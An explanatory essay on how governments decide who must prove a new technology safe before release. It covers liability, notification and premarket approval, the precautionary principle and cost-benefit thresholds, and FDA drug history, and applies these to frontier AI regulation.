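# Regulatory regimes for novel AI capabilities: precaution, burden of proof and regulatory capacity

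## Who must prove what before a new technology is released

Only some products need a government's consent before they can be sold. A drug company must run clinical trials and get a regulator's approval before it markets a new medicine. An American company that invents an industrial chemical must notify the government and wait for a finding on the chemical's safety. A company that writes a new spreadsheet program can release it without approval, but can be sued for any damage it causes. A regulatory regime is the set of rules that determine who must show what about a product's safety, to whom, and what happens when the evidence is unclear.

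Artificial intelligence is the newest field in which governments have to choose a regulatory regime. The dispute centres on frontier models, which are general-purpose AI models at or near the highest capability of their time. Most of the options have long histories in other fields. In an early proposal to license frontier models (quoted in AI Now Institute's *Why an Independent Agency and Why the FDA*), Markus Anderljung and colleagues cited existing licences in air travel, power generation, drug manufacturing and banking.

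### The range of regimes

In rough order of strictness, the main regimes are these:

| Regime | What the developer must do before release | When release may go ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Liability only | Nothing | At once; courts may award damages afterwards |
| Disclosure | Publish or report set information, such as test results | Once the information is out |
| Notification | Tell the regulator about the planned release, usually some time ahead | When the notice period ends, unless the regulator steps in |
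| Self-assessment | Judge its own product against the rules | When the developer concludes that the product complies |
| Third-party assessment | Submit to a check by a body that is neither the developer nor the regulator | When that body has finished its check and is satisfied |
| Premarket approval | Give the regulator the evidence it asks for | When the regulator says yes |
| Prohibition | Nothing it does is enough | When lawmakers lift the ban |

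Liability on its own leaves the release decision with the developer and relies on the threat of lawsuits to make it careful. *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (Shavell, 1984) names four considerations that determine whether that threat is enough: whether the firm or the authorities know more about the risk, whether the firm could pay for the harm, whether its victims would sue, and what each system costs to run. A firm that would go bankrupt after a disaster has too little to lose from causing one, so rules set in advance are most useful when the harm could exceed the firm's assets. *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (Shavell, 1983) finds that neither liability nor regulation alone reduces risk to the right level, because some injurers escape suit or cannot pay, and regulators do not know enough about the risk to set the right rule.

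Disclosure and notification both require a developer to hand over information, but only notification gives the regulator a chance to act before release. President Biden's 2023 Executive Order 14110 required developers to report certain test results for powerful AI models but gave no official the power to block the models. Since the 1970s, by contrast, American chemicals law has required companies to give notice 90 days before they start manufacturing.

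Critics object most sharply to self-assessment when the developer also writes the rules it applies. *The Conscience Fallacy* (2026) argues that under AI companies' voluntary safety policies, the developer picks the risk categories, sets the thresholds and then judges its own precautions sufficient, so that a private company decides which risks society should tolerate. The objection is weaker where a legislature has set the thresholds, although the developer still does its own measuring.

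Outside assessors could help review new technologies before release, but they may not be impartial. At a Senate Environment and Public Works Committee hearing on chemicals law in March 2026, the industry witness Richard Engler praised Safer Choice, a federal label for cleaning products. Third-party reviewers check the products' ingredients against fixed criteria, and the government makes the final decision. Senator Jeff Merkley worried that outside reviewers hired to help approve new chemicals might not be objective.

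In *An FDA for AI*, Carpenter and Ezell (2024) define premarket approval as a regime in which a regulator requires a firm to run tests and uses the results to decide whether the firm may proceed. The title refers to the US Food and Drug Administration, the best-known regulator of this kind. The two powers support each other because firms follow the regulator's testing instructions to get its approval, and the test results give the regulator a basis for its decision. Carpenter and Ezell add that approval normally exists alongside liability and other forms of control, so adopting one regime does not rule out the others.

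The European Union and a number of other countries have largely banned asbestos. When the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) tried to phase out most uses in 1989, it had to supply the evidence to justify the regulation. A federal appeals court threw the regulation out in 1991 because it did not rest on "substantial evidence", according to a later report by GAO, the US Congress's auditing office.

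### Burden, standard and default

Three separate rules determine whether a new technology can be released, and public debate often confuses them. The burden of proof determines who must produce the evidence and loses if it is too weak. The standard of proof is how strong that evidence must be. The default determines whether the release goes ahead when the regulator has not made a decision or the evidence is inconclusive.

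When a regulator reaches its deadline without a decision, the legal default determines whether a product can be sold. In a hypothetical case, a company develops a spray that keeps cut fruit fresh for a month. The law requires the company to show that the spray is more likely than not to be safe, and gives the regulator 90 days to consent or object. The company submits a three-month trial in which nobody fell ill and a study in which rats developed liver damage at very high doses. On day 90 the regulator's scientists still disagree about what the rat study implies for people, and the regulator issues no decision. The company can sell the spray on day 91 if the law permits sale unless the regulator has objected, but not if the law forbids sale until the regulator has consented. The evidence, the burden of proof and the standard of proof are the same under both rules.

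Now suppose the regulator bears the burden of justifying any restriction. If it only has to show that the spray "may" cause harm, the rat study is enough. If it must show that harm is more likely than not, the same study probably falls short, and the regulator would have to pay for a longer trial or drop the matter.

The United States has tried both defaults for new chemicals. Under the Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976, as it stood in the U.S. Code (2011), a company could start making a new chemical 90 days after notifying EPA, without waiting for a decision. EPA could intervene if it thought the chemical was risky. But where its only concern was a lack of information, it "dropped" the chemical from review, according to EPA's *Day 90 Report* (2016). The Lautenberg Act amended the law in 2016 and reversed the default. Under the current U.S. Code, a company can manufacture a new chemical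 only after EPA has reviewed the notice and made a determination. If EPA misses its deadline, it must refund the company's fee and still make a determination.

Under the new default, a company gains nothing when EPA's 90-day review period expires. By September 2016, companies had asked EPA to suspend that period for all 291 unfinished notices. They made 199 of those requests before the amendment, when EPA could already threaten an order, so the new default can explain at most the other 92.

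The 2016 default still stands, but the draft bill discussed at the Senate hearing of March 2026 touched both it and the standard. EPA would have to find that a chemical was "more likely than not" to present an unreasonable risk, rather than that it "may" present one. Senator Sheldon Whitehouse pointed out that EPA might have to decide before there was enough data to meet the higher standard, even for a chemical that later proved dangerous. Michal Freedhoff, who ran EPA's chemicals office under President Biden, said that any provision letting chemicals on to the market before EPA had finished its review would be a return to 1976. Bergeson & Campbell, the law firm that employs Engler, read the draft differently. Its *Senate Committee Examines Draft TSCA Legislation, Focusing on New Chemical Review* (2026) found no general route to market for a chemical whose review was late, apart from one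 special "stewardship pathway". In November, Aidala wrote in *The “Blue Tsunami” Brings Both Familiar Shores and Uncharted Waters* (2026) that Congress might renew the law's fee provisions before the session ended but would probably leave its substance alone.

AI developers can usually release a model without first proving it safe. *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (2026) contrasts this with aviation, where a design is considered unfit until its maker demonstrates otherwise, and argues for the aviation default in high-stakes AI. Sometimes there is also no standard for what a developer must prove. After federal safety concerns kept one AI model off the market and delayed another in 2026, the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, complained that "no one knows what would make them safe enough to release". A developer in that position can bear the burden of proof for months without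 learning what evidence would be enough. The precautionary principle, a family of rules about acting under scientific uncertainty, concerns whether doubt should count against release at all.

### Who knows more, and who pays to find out

The developer usually knows more about a new product than the regulator does, because it made the product, chose which tests to run and saw the ones that went badly. *Incentive Aware AI Regulations* (2026) finds this reasoning behind a group of AI proposals that would make the better-informed party bear the risk of failing to show compliance. These include safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. But the regulator can also know more than the developer. EPA holds files on related chemicals from many companies, and a single manufacturer may know only its own.

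Often, though, nobody has done the research needed to know whether a new technology is safe, and the burden of proof then determines who has to pay for it. GAO's *Chemical Regulation* (2005) reports that the 1976 law did not require companies to test a new chemical before notifying EPA, and only about 15 percent of notices contained any health or safety test data. Tests could take more than a year and some cost hundreds of thousands of dollars, so companies had no incentive to run them. EPA instead used computer models to compare each new chemical with others of similar molecular structure. In one study of polymers, the models predicted toxicity to rainbow trout very well but were wrong about algae growth in roughly a quarter of cases.

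EPA could order companies to test a chemical only after finding that it might present an unreasonable risk, or that large-scale production could bring substantial exposure. It also had to show that existing data were insufficient and that testing was necessary, so it needed some evidence before it could require more. GAO found that EPA had used this power for fewer than 200 of the about 62,000 chemicals already in commerce when EPA began its reviews in 1979. Restricting a chemical was harder still, and GAO's *Toxic Substances Control Act* reported that EPA had issued rules to control only nine in almost 18 years.

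Premarket approval makes the developer pay for the evidence. Carpenter and Ezell argue that firms test more under it than they otherwise would, because the regulator probably demands stronger evidence than the firm itself would want. Drug companies also have reason to stay in good standing with the regulator, because they expect to return with new products. AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024) contrasts them with AI companies, which often treat fines as a routine budget item.

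The arrangement has drawbacks, including expense and delay. Carpenter and Ezell note that the expense of approval comes mainly from the experiments done before the decision, which a small firm may be unable to afford. Engler told the Senate committee that unpredictable reviews had led many members of his industry coalition to abandon the American market and register their chemicals abroad. He spoke as an interested party, but the incentive he described is real.

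The 2016 amendment shows that a legislature can shift some of this expense to companies without formally moving the burden of proof. Companies still don't have to run any particular test before they submit a notice. But EPA can now restrict a chemical just because there is insufficient information about it, so a company that wants to sell without restrictions has a reason to produce the missing data.

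### What a regulator needs in order to check

Developers who submit evidence about their own technology have the most to gain from a favourable reading of it. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) makes the more general point that regulators need industry expertise, but that it comes with self-interest. A regulator's ability to recognise a weak submission depends on its regulatory capacity, which consists of staff, money, skill, access and legal powers.

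Funding an agency does not guarantee that it will have enough staff. Freedhoff told the Senate committee that EPA had never had the resources to meet its deadlines and had recently lost about a quarter of its staff. Senator John Curtis recalled an earlier time when Congress had appropriated the money and EPA still did not have the employees. Total headcount can also overstate an agency's capacity to enforce rules. According to *Regulating AI Agents* (2026), the European Union's AI Office reportedly had 125 staff in late 2025, close to its target of 140, but they were spread over six units, including one for "AI for Societal Good", and only some of them work on enforcement.

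Skill is the scarcest of the five in AI, because regulators compete with companies that pay specialists far more. Article 70(3) of the EU's AI Act, quoted in *Creating Cybersecurity Regulatory Mechanisms, as Seen Through EU and US Law* (2025), obliges member states to give their authorities enough permanent staff with an in-depth understanding of AI. Without such staff, a regulator can still confirm that a developer ran tests and filled in the forms. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) warns that these checks don't judge quality, so they improve safety only if lawmakers listed the right procedures.

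Access means that a regulator can see the product, the test records and the people who ran the tests. Drug regulators have unusually good access because companies must register a drug before they try it on people, and hospitals and outside scientists take part in the trials. Secrecy rules can limit how a regulator uses the information it sees. EPA officials told GAO that about 95 percent of notices for new chemicals contained some information that companies claimed was confidential, and EPA generally could not share that information with state regulators or foreign governments.

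Legal powers to demand documents, inspect, fine or stop a release are the easiest part of regulatory capacity to overrate, because they are the easiest to find in a statute. *Beyond Falsehoods 2026* (2026), a survey of misinformation laws around the world, concludes that formal powers do not by themselves show that a regulator can enforce the law, and proposes counting staff, funding and caseloads. *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (2026) likewise grades an oversight body's authority separately from its resources and expertise. It also grades independence, which affects whether a capable regulator will use its powers against a company the government favours.

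### Five questions for any regime

Laws on drugs, crops, aircraft and AI models use different terms for who must prove what before release, and the same term can refer to different rules. We can compare these laws by asking the same five questions about each.

1. **What triggers the duty?** A law may attach it to a new product, a new use, or the size of the developer. In 2005 an American chemical company could increase production or change a chemical's uses after EPA's review without sending a new notice, unless EPA had written a specific rule.
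2. **Who must show what?** A duty to hand over existing data is much lighter than a duty to run new tests, and a duty to show that a product is safe is heavier than a duty to show that someone followed a procedure.
3. **To what standard?** The answer may be a phrase in a statute, a threshold that the developer chose, or nothing that anyone has written down.
4. **What happens in doubt?** This covers both a regulator that cannot decide and one that has not yet replied.
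5. **Who checks, and with what means?** If the checker lacks the staff or skill to test what it receives, an approval regime may in practice amount to self-assessment with a waiting period.

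## Whether doubt should count against release

The precautionary principle allows a government to act against a serious harm before scientists have proved it. Versions of the principle differ on whether the government has to act and who must produce the missing evidence. The idea entered German environmental policy in the mid-1970s as the *Vorsorgeprinzip*. By 2003, at least fourteen international documents contained some variation on it (Sunstein, *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, 2003).

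### Three texts and the burden of proof

Under Principle 15 of the United Nations' *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development* (1992), governments facing "threats of serious or irreversible damage" may not cite a "lack of full scientific certainty" as a reason for "postponing cost-effective measures to prevent environmental degradation". The principle does not specify who must prove what. A country could make its regulator produce all the evidence against a product and still comply, provided that it did not insist on certainty.

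In January 1998 the American Science and Environmental Health Network (SEHN) helped convene 32 scientists, lawyers, campaigners and others at Wingspread, a conference centre in Wisconsin. Their statement, in SEHN's *Wingspread Conference on the Precautionary Principle* (1998), called for precautions whenever an activity "raises threats of harm to human health or the environment", even if the causal links "are not fully established scientifically". The threat no longer had to be serious or irreversible, and the measures no longer had to be cost-effective. The statement also placed the burden of proof on "the proponent of an activity, rather than the public". It did not set a standard of proof, and Sunstein points out that everything depends on what the proponent has to show. Few products could be shown to be certainly harmless, though many could be shown to be probably safe.

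The European Commission's *Communication from the Commission on the precautionary principle* (2000) places the burden of proof on producers only in some cases. European law already required approval before anyone could sell drugs, pesticides or food additives. The Commission described this as reversing the burden of proof, because the law treated these products as hazardous until businesses showed otherwise. For other products, a consumer, a citizens' group or a public authority may have to demonstrate the danger. Lawmakers could move the burden to the producer case by case, but the Commission refused to make this a general rule. It also wanted officials to identify a possible harm and evaluate the science before they invoked the principle.

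Most experts do not think that the precautionary principle itself calls for bans or a reversed burden of proof, according to the European Parliament's research service (EPRS, 2015), but some stricter versions do reverse the burden. Sunstein quotes the legal scholar Richard Stewart's list of versions. The two mildest allow regulation despite uncertainty or add a margin of safety. The two strictest require the best available technology, or prohibit the activity, unless its supporters can show that it presents "no appreciable risk". This is a very demanding standard of proof, whereas the Wingspread statement does not specify one.

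### A simple release rule

A regulator can make two errors: a false approval, which lets through a harmful product, and a false refusal, which keeps out a good one. Let *p* be the probability that a product causes a serious harm of size *H*, and let *B* be its benefit if it is safe. Refusing the product brings neither the harm nor the benefit, so refusal is worth zero. Release is worth *B* with probability 1 − *p*, and costs *H* with probability *p*. On average, release is better than refusal when

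(1 − *p*) × *B* − *p* × *H* > 0

Moving the terms that contain *p* to one side gives *B* > *p* × (*B* + *H*), and therefore

*p* < *B* / (*B* + *H*)

Suppose the spray that keeps cut fruit fresh would bring $100 million in benefits if it is safe, but do $900 million of damage if it harms people's livers. Releasing it is worthwhile on average only if the chance of harm is below 100 / (100 + 900), or 10 percent. At a 5 percent chance of harm, release gains $50 million on average (0.95 × 100 − 0.05 × 900). At 15 percent, it loses $50 million on average. If the damage would instead be $9.9 billion, the threshold falls to 1 percent.

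The formula also gives the right standard of proof. With a 10 percent threshold, the regulator should release the spray only if it is more than 90 percent confident that the spray is safe. A law that requires the spray to be "more likely than not" safe sets the threshold at 50 percent, which is correct only if a false approval is exactly as bad as a false refusal. Under the formula, doubt counts against release, and it counts more as the possible harm grows.

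### When nobody knows the probability

Experts on a new technology may agree only on a range for *p*. If they put the chance of liver damage between 2 and 30 percent, the 10 percent threshold lies inside the range, so the regulator can't apply the rule. The regulator could take the midpoint, 16 percent, and refuse the spray, but it would have no more evidence for that figure than for any other in the range.

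Some philosophers would set the probabilities aside. The maximin rule is to choose the option with the least bad worst outcome. Release could lose $900 million and refusal is worth zero, so a regulator following maximin would refuse the spray even if the benefits were a trillion dollars. The minimax regret rule is to choose the option that could fall least short of the best available result. Releasing a harmful spray falls $900 million short, and refusing a safe one falls short by the lost benefit. A regulator following this rule would therefore refuse the spray if the benefit were $100 million and release it if the benefit were $1 billion. Steel, in *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle*, notes that different authors have based the precautionary principle on each of these rules, even though the two can conflict.

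A regulator can also use probabilities but give more weight to bad outcomes. *Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* (2023) distinguishes two reasons for doing so. One is an aversion to acting on unknown probabilities. The other, which the article argues for, is that worse outcomes deserve more attention even when we know how likely they are. A regulator that counted every chance of serious harm double would release the fruit spray only if the actual chance were below 5 percent. Sunstein thinks most people choose this way, and would rather lose $20 for certain than take a 1 percent chance of losing $1,980, although the gamble costs slightly less on average.

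### Irreversible harm and the value of waiting

In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974), Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher considered whether to develop a natural area irreversibly or preserve it, which would still allow development later. If new information may arrive in the meantime, comparing expected benefits today makes development look better than it is, because the comparison omits the value of keeping the choice open, which economists call option value. This value exists even for a decision-maker who is not averse to risk.

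Option value can reverse the decision about the fruit spray. Suppose the chance of harm is 8 percent, just below the threshold, so that immediate release is worth $20 million on average (0.92 × 100 − 0.08 × 900). A one-year trial would settle whether the spray is harmful, but the delay would reduce the benefit from $100 million to $90 million. Waiting is worth $82.8 million on average (0.92 × 90), before the cost of the trial, because the regulator would approve the spray only if the trial cleared it. This is $62.8 million more than immediate release, so the trial is worthwhile if it costs less than that.

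This result depends on the harm being irreversible. Suppose the regulator could release the spray now, watch for liver damage and, if it appeared, withdraw the spray after a year with only $90 million of harm done. Immediate release would then be worth $84.8 million (0.92 × 100 − 0.08 × 90), slightly more than waiting. The result also depends on the trial being informative. If the damage took twenty years to appear, the regulator would face the same decision a year later with $10 million less to gain.

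The European Commission made precautionary measures provisional for a similar reason. Governments must review them as the science develops, and should continue research to provide evidence for those reviews. World trade rules on food safety similarly require a country that restricts a product on incomplete evidence to seek the missing information and reconsider within a reasonable time. A government that bans a product and funds no research may never learn enough to decide whether to lift the ban. But some information comes only from use. A side effect that affects one person in 100,000 will probably not appear in a trial of 1,000 people, so a regulator may learn more from a limited, closely watched release than from another year of waiting.

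### Sunstein's objection and two replies

Sunstein accepts weak versions of the precautionary principle, such as the one in the United Nations' Rio Declaration, which he considers close to a truism. He objects to a strong version, under which a government must regulate whenever there is a scientifically plausible risk to health, safety or the environment, even if the evidence is speculative and the regulation is expensive. He argues that this version gives no guidance because regulation also creates risks, so the principle, taken literally, forbids both regulating and doing nothing.

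The strong precautionary principle counts against both asbestos and EPA's attempt to ban it, because many of the likely substitutes were also known to cause cancer. A ban on nuclear power may lead a country to burn more coal. Slow drug approval protects patients from bad drugs but also deprives them of good ones. In 2001 the US government was considering cutting the permitted level of arsenic in drinking water from 50 to 10 parts per billion, at a cost of more than $200 million a year. Estimates of the lives the lower limit would save each year ranged from 5 to 112. The head of EPA worried that the expense would force some water companies to close, leaving their customers to dig wells with even more arsenic in the water.

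In terms of the release rule, Sunstein's point is that refusal may be worth less than zero. If keeping the fruit spray off the market causes $50 million of illness from spoiled fruit, the threshold for release rises from 10 to 15 percent. Sunstein thinks people overlook such harms partly because they dislike losses more than they value equal gains, and partly because they wrongly assume nature is benign. The precautionary principle seems to give clear advice only because they consider one risk at a time.

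In *A core precautionary principle* (2006), the philosopher Stephen Gardiner defends a restricted maximin rule, which limits precaution to cases where this problem should not arise. As Steel summarises it, the rule applies when nobody knows the probabilities, the precaution is certain to prevent catastrophe and costs very little, and every alternative might end in catastrophe. Steel objects that these conditions make the decision easy, because several rules that usually give different answers would all recommend the precaution, whereas most real disputes involve costly precautions. *There is no core to precaution* (2009) questions whether a core exists. It describes various precautionary practices in navigation and argues that nobody can rank them from weak to strong.

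Steel's own reply relies on proportionality, the idea that a precaution should match the risk. In his account, a precaution is acceptable only if the version of the principle that supports it does not also forbid it. Among the acceptable precautions, the government should choose the least costly. Steel rejects the easier answer of requiring a minimum amount of evidence before the principle applies, because the harms of regulation may meet the same requirement. He also rejects an appeal to the special importance of not causing harm, since a government may cause harm by regulating.

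Suppose the precautionary principle calls for action whenever there is credible evidence that something could kill more than 1,000 people. If there is such evidence about the fruit spray but not about a ban on it, a ban is acceptable, although a warning label that prevented the same deaths at lower cost would be better. If there is also credible evidence that a ban would cause more than 1,000 deaths from food poisoning, the government has to look for a milder measure. Applying the same test to the spray and the ban answers the charge of incoherence, but the results depend heavily on the test the government chooses. The principle also offers no help if there is credible evidence that every available measure could kill more than 1,000 people.

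### The argument from ruin

Taleb, Read and colleagues (2014), in *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)*, propose a very strict rule for the small class of harms that could spread through a whole system and leave it unable to ever recover, such as human extinction. Under this rule, an action suspected of risking such harm should not go ahead unless its safety is nearly certain, and its proponents bear the burden of proof. For local or recoverable harms, Taleb and colleagues accept ordinary cost-benefit analysis.

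Part of their argument is that small risks of total loss add up when repeated, though each may look reasonable on its own. A gambler who loses everything cannot return to the table. A society that takes a one-in-10,000 risk of ruin 10,000 times has a 63 percent chance of being ruined, and after 50,000 such risks the chance is above 99 percent.

They also treat the harm of ruin as infinite, because ruin is permanent. As *H* grows without limit, *B* / (*B* + *H*) falls to zero, so no finite benefit can justify even a tiny probability of ruin. Doubt about the scientific models strengthens the case for precaution, because greater uncertainty makes extreme outcomes more likely.

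Taleb and colleagues put genetically modified crops under the strict rule because the crops can spread and crossbreed with wild plants. They exempt small-scale nuclear power because they regard its dangers as local. The outcome therefore depends almost entirely on how a technology is classified, and people who disagree about whether a harm could become global will reach opposite conclusions from the same rule.

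The repetition argument shows that a society cannot take such risks indefinitely, but it does not follow that the society must refuse any particular one. Sunstein's objection also applies to the argument from infinite harm. Suppose a new vaccine carries a tiny risk of ruin, but so does the pandemic it might prevent. The expected harm is then infinite whether or not the government releases the vaccine, so comparing expected harms cannot show which choice is better.

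### Permissionless innovation

In *Permissionless Innovation* (2014), the American policy analyst Adam Thierer argues that the law should generally allow people to experiment with new technologies and business models, and that anyone who wants to stop them should have to make a compelling case that the invention will bring serious harm. Under this rule, the regulator bears the burden of proof, and release goes ahead when the evidence is inconclusive.

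Thierer's main reason is that nobody can foresee how people will use a new technology. He argues that a society that tries to prevent every hypothetical worst case will also lose many of the best outcomes. People discover problems by trial and error and adapt to them, often faster than officials could have predicted them. To deal with harms, Thierer prefers lawsuits, competition, education and social norms to requiring permission in advance. He accepts precaution where the harm would be catastrophic and irreversible.

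*Precaution (Of A Sort) Without Principle*, from the Competitive Enterprise Institute, a free-market advocacy group, argues against the assumption that too much regulation does little harm. It blames precautionary regulation for tens of thousands of deaths. Any such figure is hard to check because it depends on how well the products that regulation kept off the market would have worked.

Lawsuits have the limits that Shavell identified, and they also fail when victims cannot trace the harm to the product. Thierer's argument is therefore most convincing for products whose harms appear quickly and affect a few people at a time.

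### What each position has to assume

Thierer and Taleb would probably both restrict a technology if they agreed that it could cause an irreversible global catastrophe. They differ over how many technologies fit that description, and over who has to show it. The other positions also depend on facts about the product and the people regulating it:

| Position | What to do in doubt | What must be true |
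|---|---|---|
| Weak precaution | Do not treat uncertainty as a reason to wait before regulating | Another rule settles who must prove what |
| Strong precaution | Restrict the product until its proponent proves it safe | Restriction is less dangerous than release, and the proponent can obtain the evidence |
| Release threshold | Release if *p* is below *B* / (*B* + *H*) | Someone can estimate all three quantities |
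| Option value | Wait for more evidence | Release would do lasting harm, and useful information will arrive without it |
| Ruin argument | Refuse without near-certainty of safety | The harm could be global and permanent, and refusal carries no similar risk |
| Permissionless innovation | Release unless someone shows serious harm | People will notice harm early, stop it and obtain compensation |

The right position may depend on the product. For example, a new phone app and a modified virus differ on nearly every entry in the last column.

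### When the applicant decides how much evidence to gather

In an approval regime, the company usually pays for the research and decides when to stop. *Research and the Approval Process* (Henry and Ottaviani, 2019) models how this affects the regulator's decision. In the model, a company and a regulator start with the same belief about whether a product is good, and both see the research results as they gradually arrive. The company earns the same profit from approval whether the product is good or bad, while the regulator gains from approving a good product and loses from approving a bad one.

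Suppose first that the company can apply only once and the regulator must then approve or reject the product. The regulator approves if the evidence meets its break-even point, which is equivalent to the release threshold. The company therefore stops testing as soon as the results reach that point. It abandons the product if the results become bad enough that more research is unlikely to pay off.

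Companies that stop testing once they reach the approval threshold can eliminate the whole public benefit of regulation. In an example with 100 fruit sprays, 50 are safe and the threshold is again 10 percent. Testing is free, so companies test each spray until the regulator is either 90 percent confident that it is safe or certain that it is harmful. All 50 safe sprays win approval, and so do about 5.6 harmful ones on average, because one approved spray in ten is harmful. In total, the safe sprays bring $5 billion in benefits and the harmful ones do $5 billion of damage. The public is no better off than if the regulator had refused every spray, even though the regulator applied the correct threshold each time.

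A regulator that can ask for more evidence does better than one that must decide immediately. When the expected benefits of approval only just match the expected harms, the regulator loses nothing by waiting, and the company pays for the extra research. If research is free and delay does no harm, the regulator can wait until it is certain, and so avoid both approving bad products and rejecting good ones. But if research is expensive, a higher standard makes companies give up sooner, and some of the products they abandon are good.

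The regulator does better still by committing to a standard before the research starts. Ideally, this standard is a little lower than the one it would otherwise end up demanding, which encourages companies to continue testing after disappointing results. Companies benefit too. Even without an announcement, companies in the model can work out what the regulator will require. AI developers may therefore have even less reason to invest in evidence than the companies in the model if, as the Cato Institute described, nobody knows what would be enough.

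Henry and Ottaviani also find that if research is expensive enough, society does best when the company can make a single take-it-or-leave-it application. The regulator in their model ignores the company's research costs and profits, so it demands too much evidence and discourages worthwhile research. They reach this conclusion by valuing a dollar of company profit the same as a dollar of public benefit. Someone who gave profit less weight would favour the powerful regulator more often.

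The model's conclusions also depend on how much the regulator can see. They stay the same if the company sees its test results privately but can prove them to the regulator, provided the regulator knows how long the research lasted. Otherwise the company could run many tests and show only the good results. The basic model also leaves out lawsuits and reputational damage, which would give the company its own reason to avoid selling a harmful product.

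Henry and Ottaviani compare their three arrangements to stages in the history of American drug regulation. In the early twentieth century, companies could decide when to market a drug, and doctors and patients judged the available evidence. A 1938 law created a formal approval process, and the FDA gradually gained the power to ask for more data. After amendments in 1962, the agency could set standards before the research began.

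## Drugs and AI medical devices in the United States

The FDA applies different burdens of proof to drugs and medical devices. A company must show that a new drug is safe and that it works, but for a new device it can often show instead that the device is much like one already on sale. Nearly all AI-enabled medical devices sold in the United States reached the market by this easier route.

### The two drug laws

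In 1937 more than 100 Americans died after taking Elixir Sulfanilamide, an antibacterial medicine whose maker had used a poisonous solvent and had not tested the mixture for safety. The next year, Congress required companies to file an application, with reports of their safety tests, before selling a new drug. The application took effect 60 days after filing unless officials stepped in, and they could postpone that date to the 180th day at most. Officials had to offer the company a hearing before refusing an application, which they could do if the tests did not show that the drug was safe or if there was too little information to tell.

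Inconclusive evidence was therefore grounds for rejecting a drug, but the company could sell it if the government did not respond in time. In practice, the FDA could delay the deadline because it did not count an incomplete application as filed. Frances Kelsey, an FDA reviewer, used this power to hold up thalidomide, a sedative already popular in Europe. From the autumn of 1960, she repeatedly told the American company that its application was incomplete. While she waited for better data, doctors abroad discovered that the drug caused severe birth defects.

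Companies had filed 13,000 applications under the old law by 1962, according to *Part III* of the FDA's history of the agency. Congress reversed the default with the *Drug Amendments of 1962*, which barred companies from selling a new drug until the FDA had approved it. The agency had 180 days to approve an application or offer a hearing, but if it missed the deadline, the drug stayed off the market.

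The 1962 law also required "substantial evidence" that a drug would have the effect its label claimed. Congress defined this as "adequate and well-controlled investigations", including clinical studies, by qualified experts, from which such experts could "fairly and responsibly" conclude that the drug would work as claimed. The standard did not require certainty, but a company could no longer rely on testimonials from doctors.

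The company still bore the burden of proof after approval. The FDA had to withdraw a drug if new information left it without substantial evidence of effectiveness, even if nobody had shown that the drug was ineffective. The U.S. Supreme Court described one such withdrawal in the case that resulted from it. A company that sold products containing citrus bioflavonoid, a plant extract, argued that they were exempt from the new rule and submitted no well-controlled studies, so the FDA withdrew approval of the products.

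The FDA also applied the new test to drugs that had reached the market under the 1938 law, which did not require evidence that they worked. By 1984 it had found 1,051 of 3,443 products, about 31 percent, to be ineffective.

### Peltzman and the missing drugs

A higher standard of proof can also keep out good drugs. The economist Sam Peltzman made the best-known attempt to count them in *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation* (1973). He looked at new chemical entities, which are drugs with a single chemical formula that nobody has marketed before. He reported that American companies introduced an average of 41.5 a year from 1951 to 1962, but only 16.1 a year from 1963 to 1970.

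Something other than the law could have caused the fall, so Peltzman estimated how many drugs companies would have introduced without it. His model predicted each year's total from earlier prescription sales, earlier spending on doctors and the number of drugs already developed. Fitted to data from 1948 to 1962, it predicted about 41 new drugs a year after 1962, 25 more than companies actually introduced. He also compared the United States with Britain. American companies had introduced 1.13 new drugs for every British one in 1960 and 1961, but only 0.52 between 1966 and 1971.

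Fewer new drugs might still have been good for patients if the missing ones were ineffective. Peltzman used sales data to compare the benefits patients lost by going without effective drugs with the money they saved by not buying ineffective ones, and checked the result against experts' ratings of the drugs. He concluded that the losses were much larger, and that the net cost to patients was equivalent to a 5 to 10 percent tax on all their drug spending.

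The model used only 15 annual observations, and the number of new drugs had already fallen from 63 in 1959 to 27 just before the law passed. Peltzman attributed almost all of that earlier fall to market conditions and the entire later shortfall to the law. In a 1975 comment in the same journal, Thomas McGuire, Richard Nelson and Thomas Spavins questioned his use of sales to measure what drugs were worth. The FDA's review of older drugs gives their doubt some support, since companies had sold hundreds of products that lacked good evidence of any effect. Peltzman also left safety out of this estimate, so it excludes the benefit of any disaster the law prevented.

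Even so, the cost of developing a drug rose to about $24 million by 1976, 10 to 20 times the figure in the early 1960s, according to *The Safety and Efficacy of New Drug Approval*. Development time rose from a couple of years to most of a decade. *The Politics of Policy Analysis* describes an "exceedingly chilly" response from the policy community to studies that weighed such costs against the benefits of regulation.

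*Peltzman Revisited* applies the same accounting to two more recent changes. After Congress renewed the fee programme for generic drugs in 2017 and barriers to entry fell, more manufacturers entered the market and prices dropped. Cheaper generics reduce the reward for inventing new drugs, but the benefit to consumers was larger. The paper also finds very large net benefits from the faster approval of vaccines in 2020. Neither result shows that the FDA should relax its standards for every product, because a generic copies a drug whose effects doctors already know, and a pandemic makes each month of delay unusually harmful.

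### How strict a trial should be

A company tests a drug by comparing patients who take it with similar patients who do not. Even a useless drug sometimes appears to work, because more of the patients who take it happen to recover. The conventional threshold allows a 2.5 percent chance of this error. The FDA has traditionally asked for two successful trials, which makes it much less likely to approve a useless drug but more likely to reject one that works.

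Suppose companies test 1,000 useless drugs and 1,000 useful ones, in trials large enough to detect a useful drug 80 percent of the time. If one success is enough, about 25 useless drugs and 800 useful ones pass. If each drug needs two successes, fewer than one useless drug passes on average (1,000 × 0.025 × 0.025), but only 640 useful ones do (1,000 × 0.8 × 0.8). The second trial keeps out about 24 useless drugs, but also 160 useful ones.

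In *Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?* (2019), Leah Isakov, Andrew Lo and Vahid Montazerhodjat calculated which threshold would do the least harm for each disease. They used American data on deaths and disability to estimate the harm from each error, then looked for the trial design with the lowest expected harm. For pancreatic cancer, which kills most patients quickly and has few good treatments, the best threshold was between 23.9 and 27.8 percent, about ten times the conventional one. For prostate cancer it was between 1.2 and 1.5 percent, which is stricter than the conventional threshold. By this analysis, the FDA is too cautious about some diseases and not cautious enough about others.

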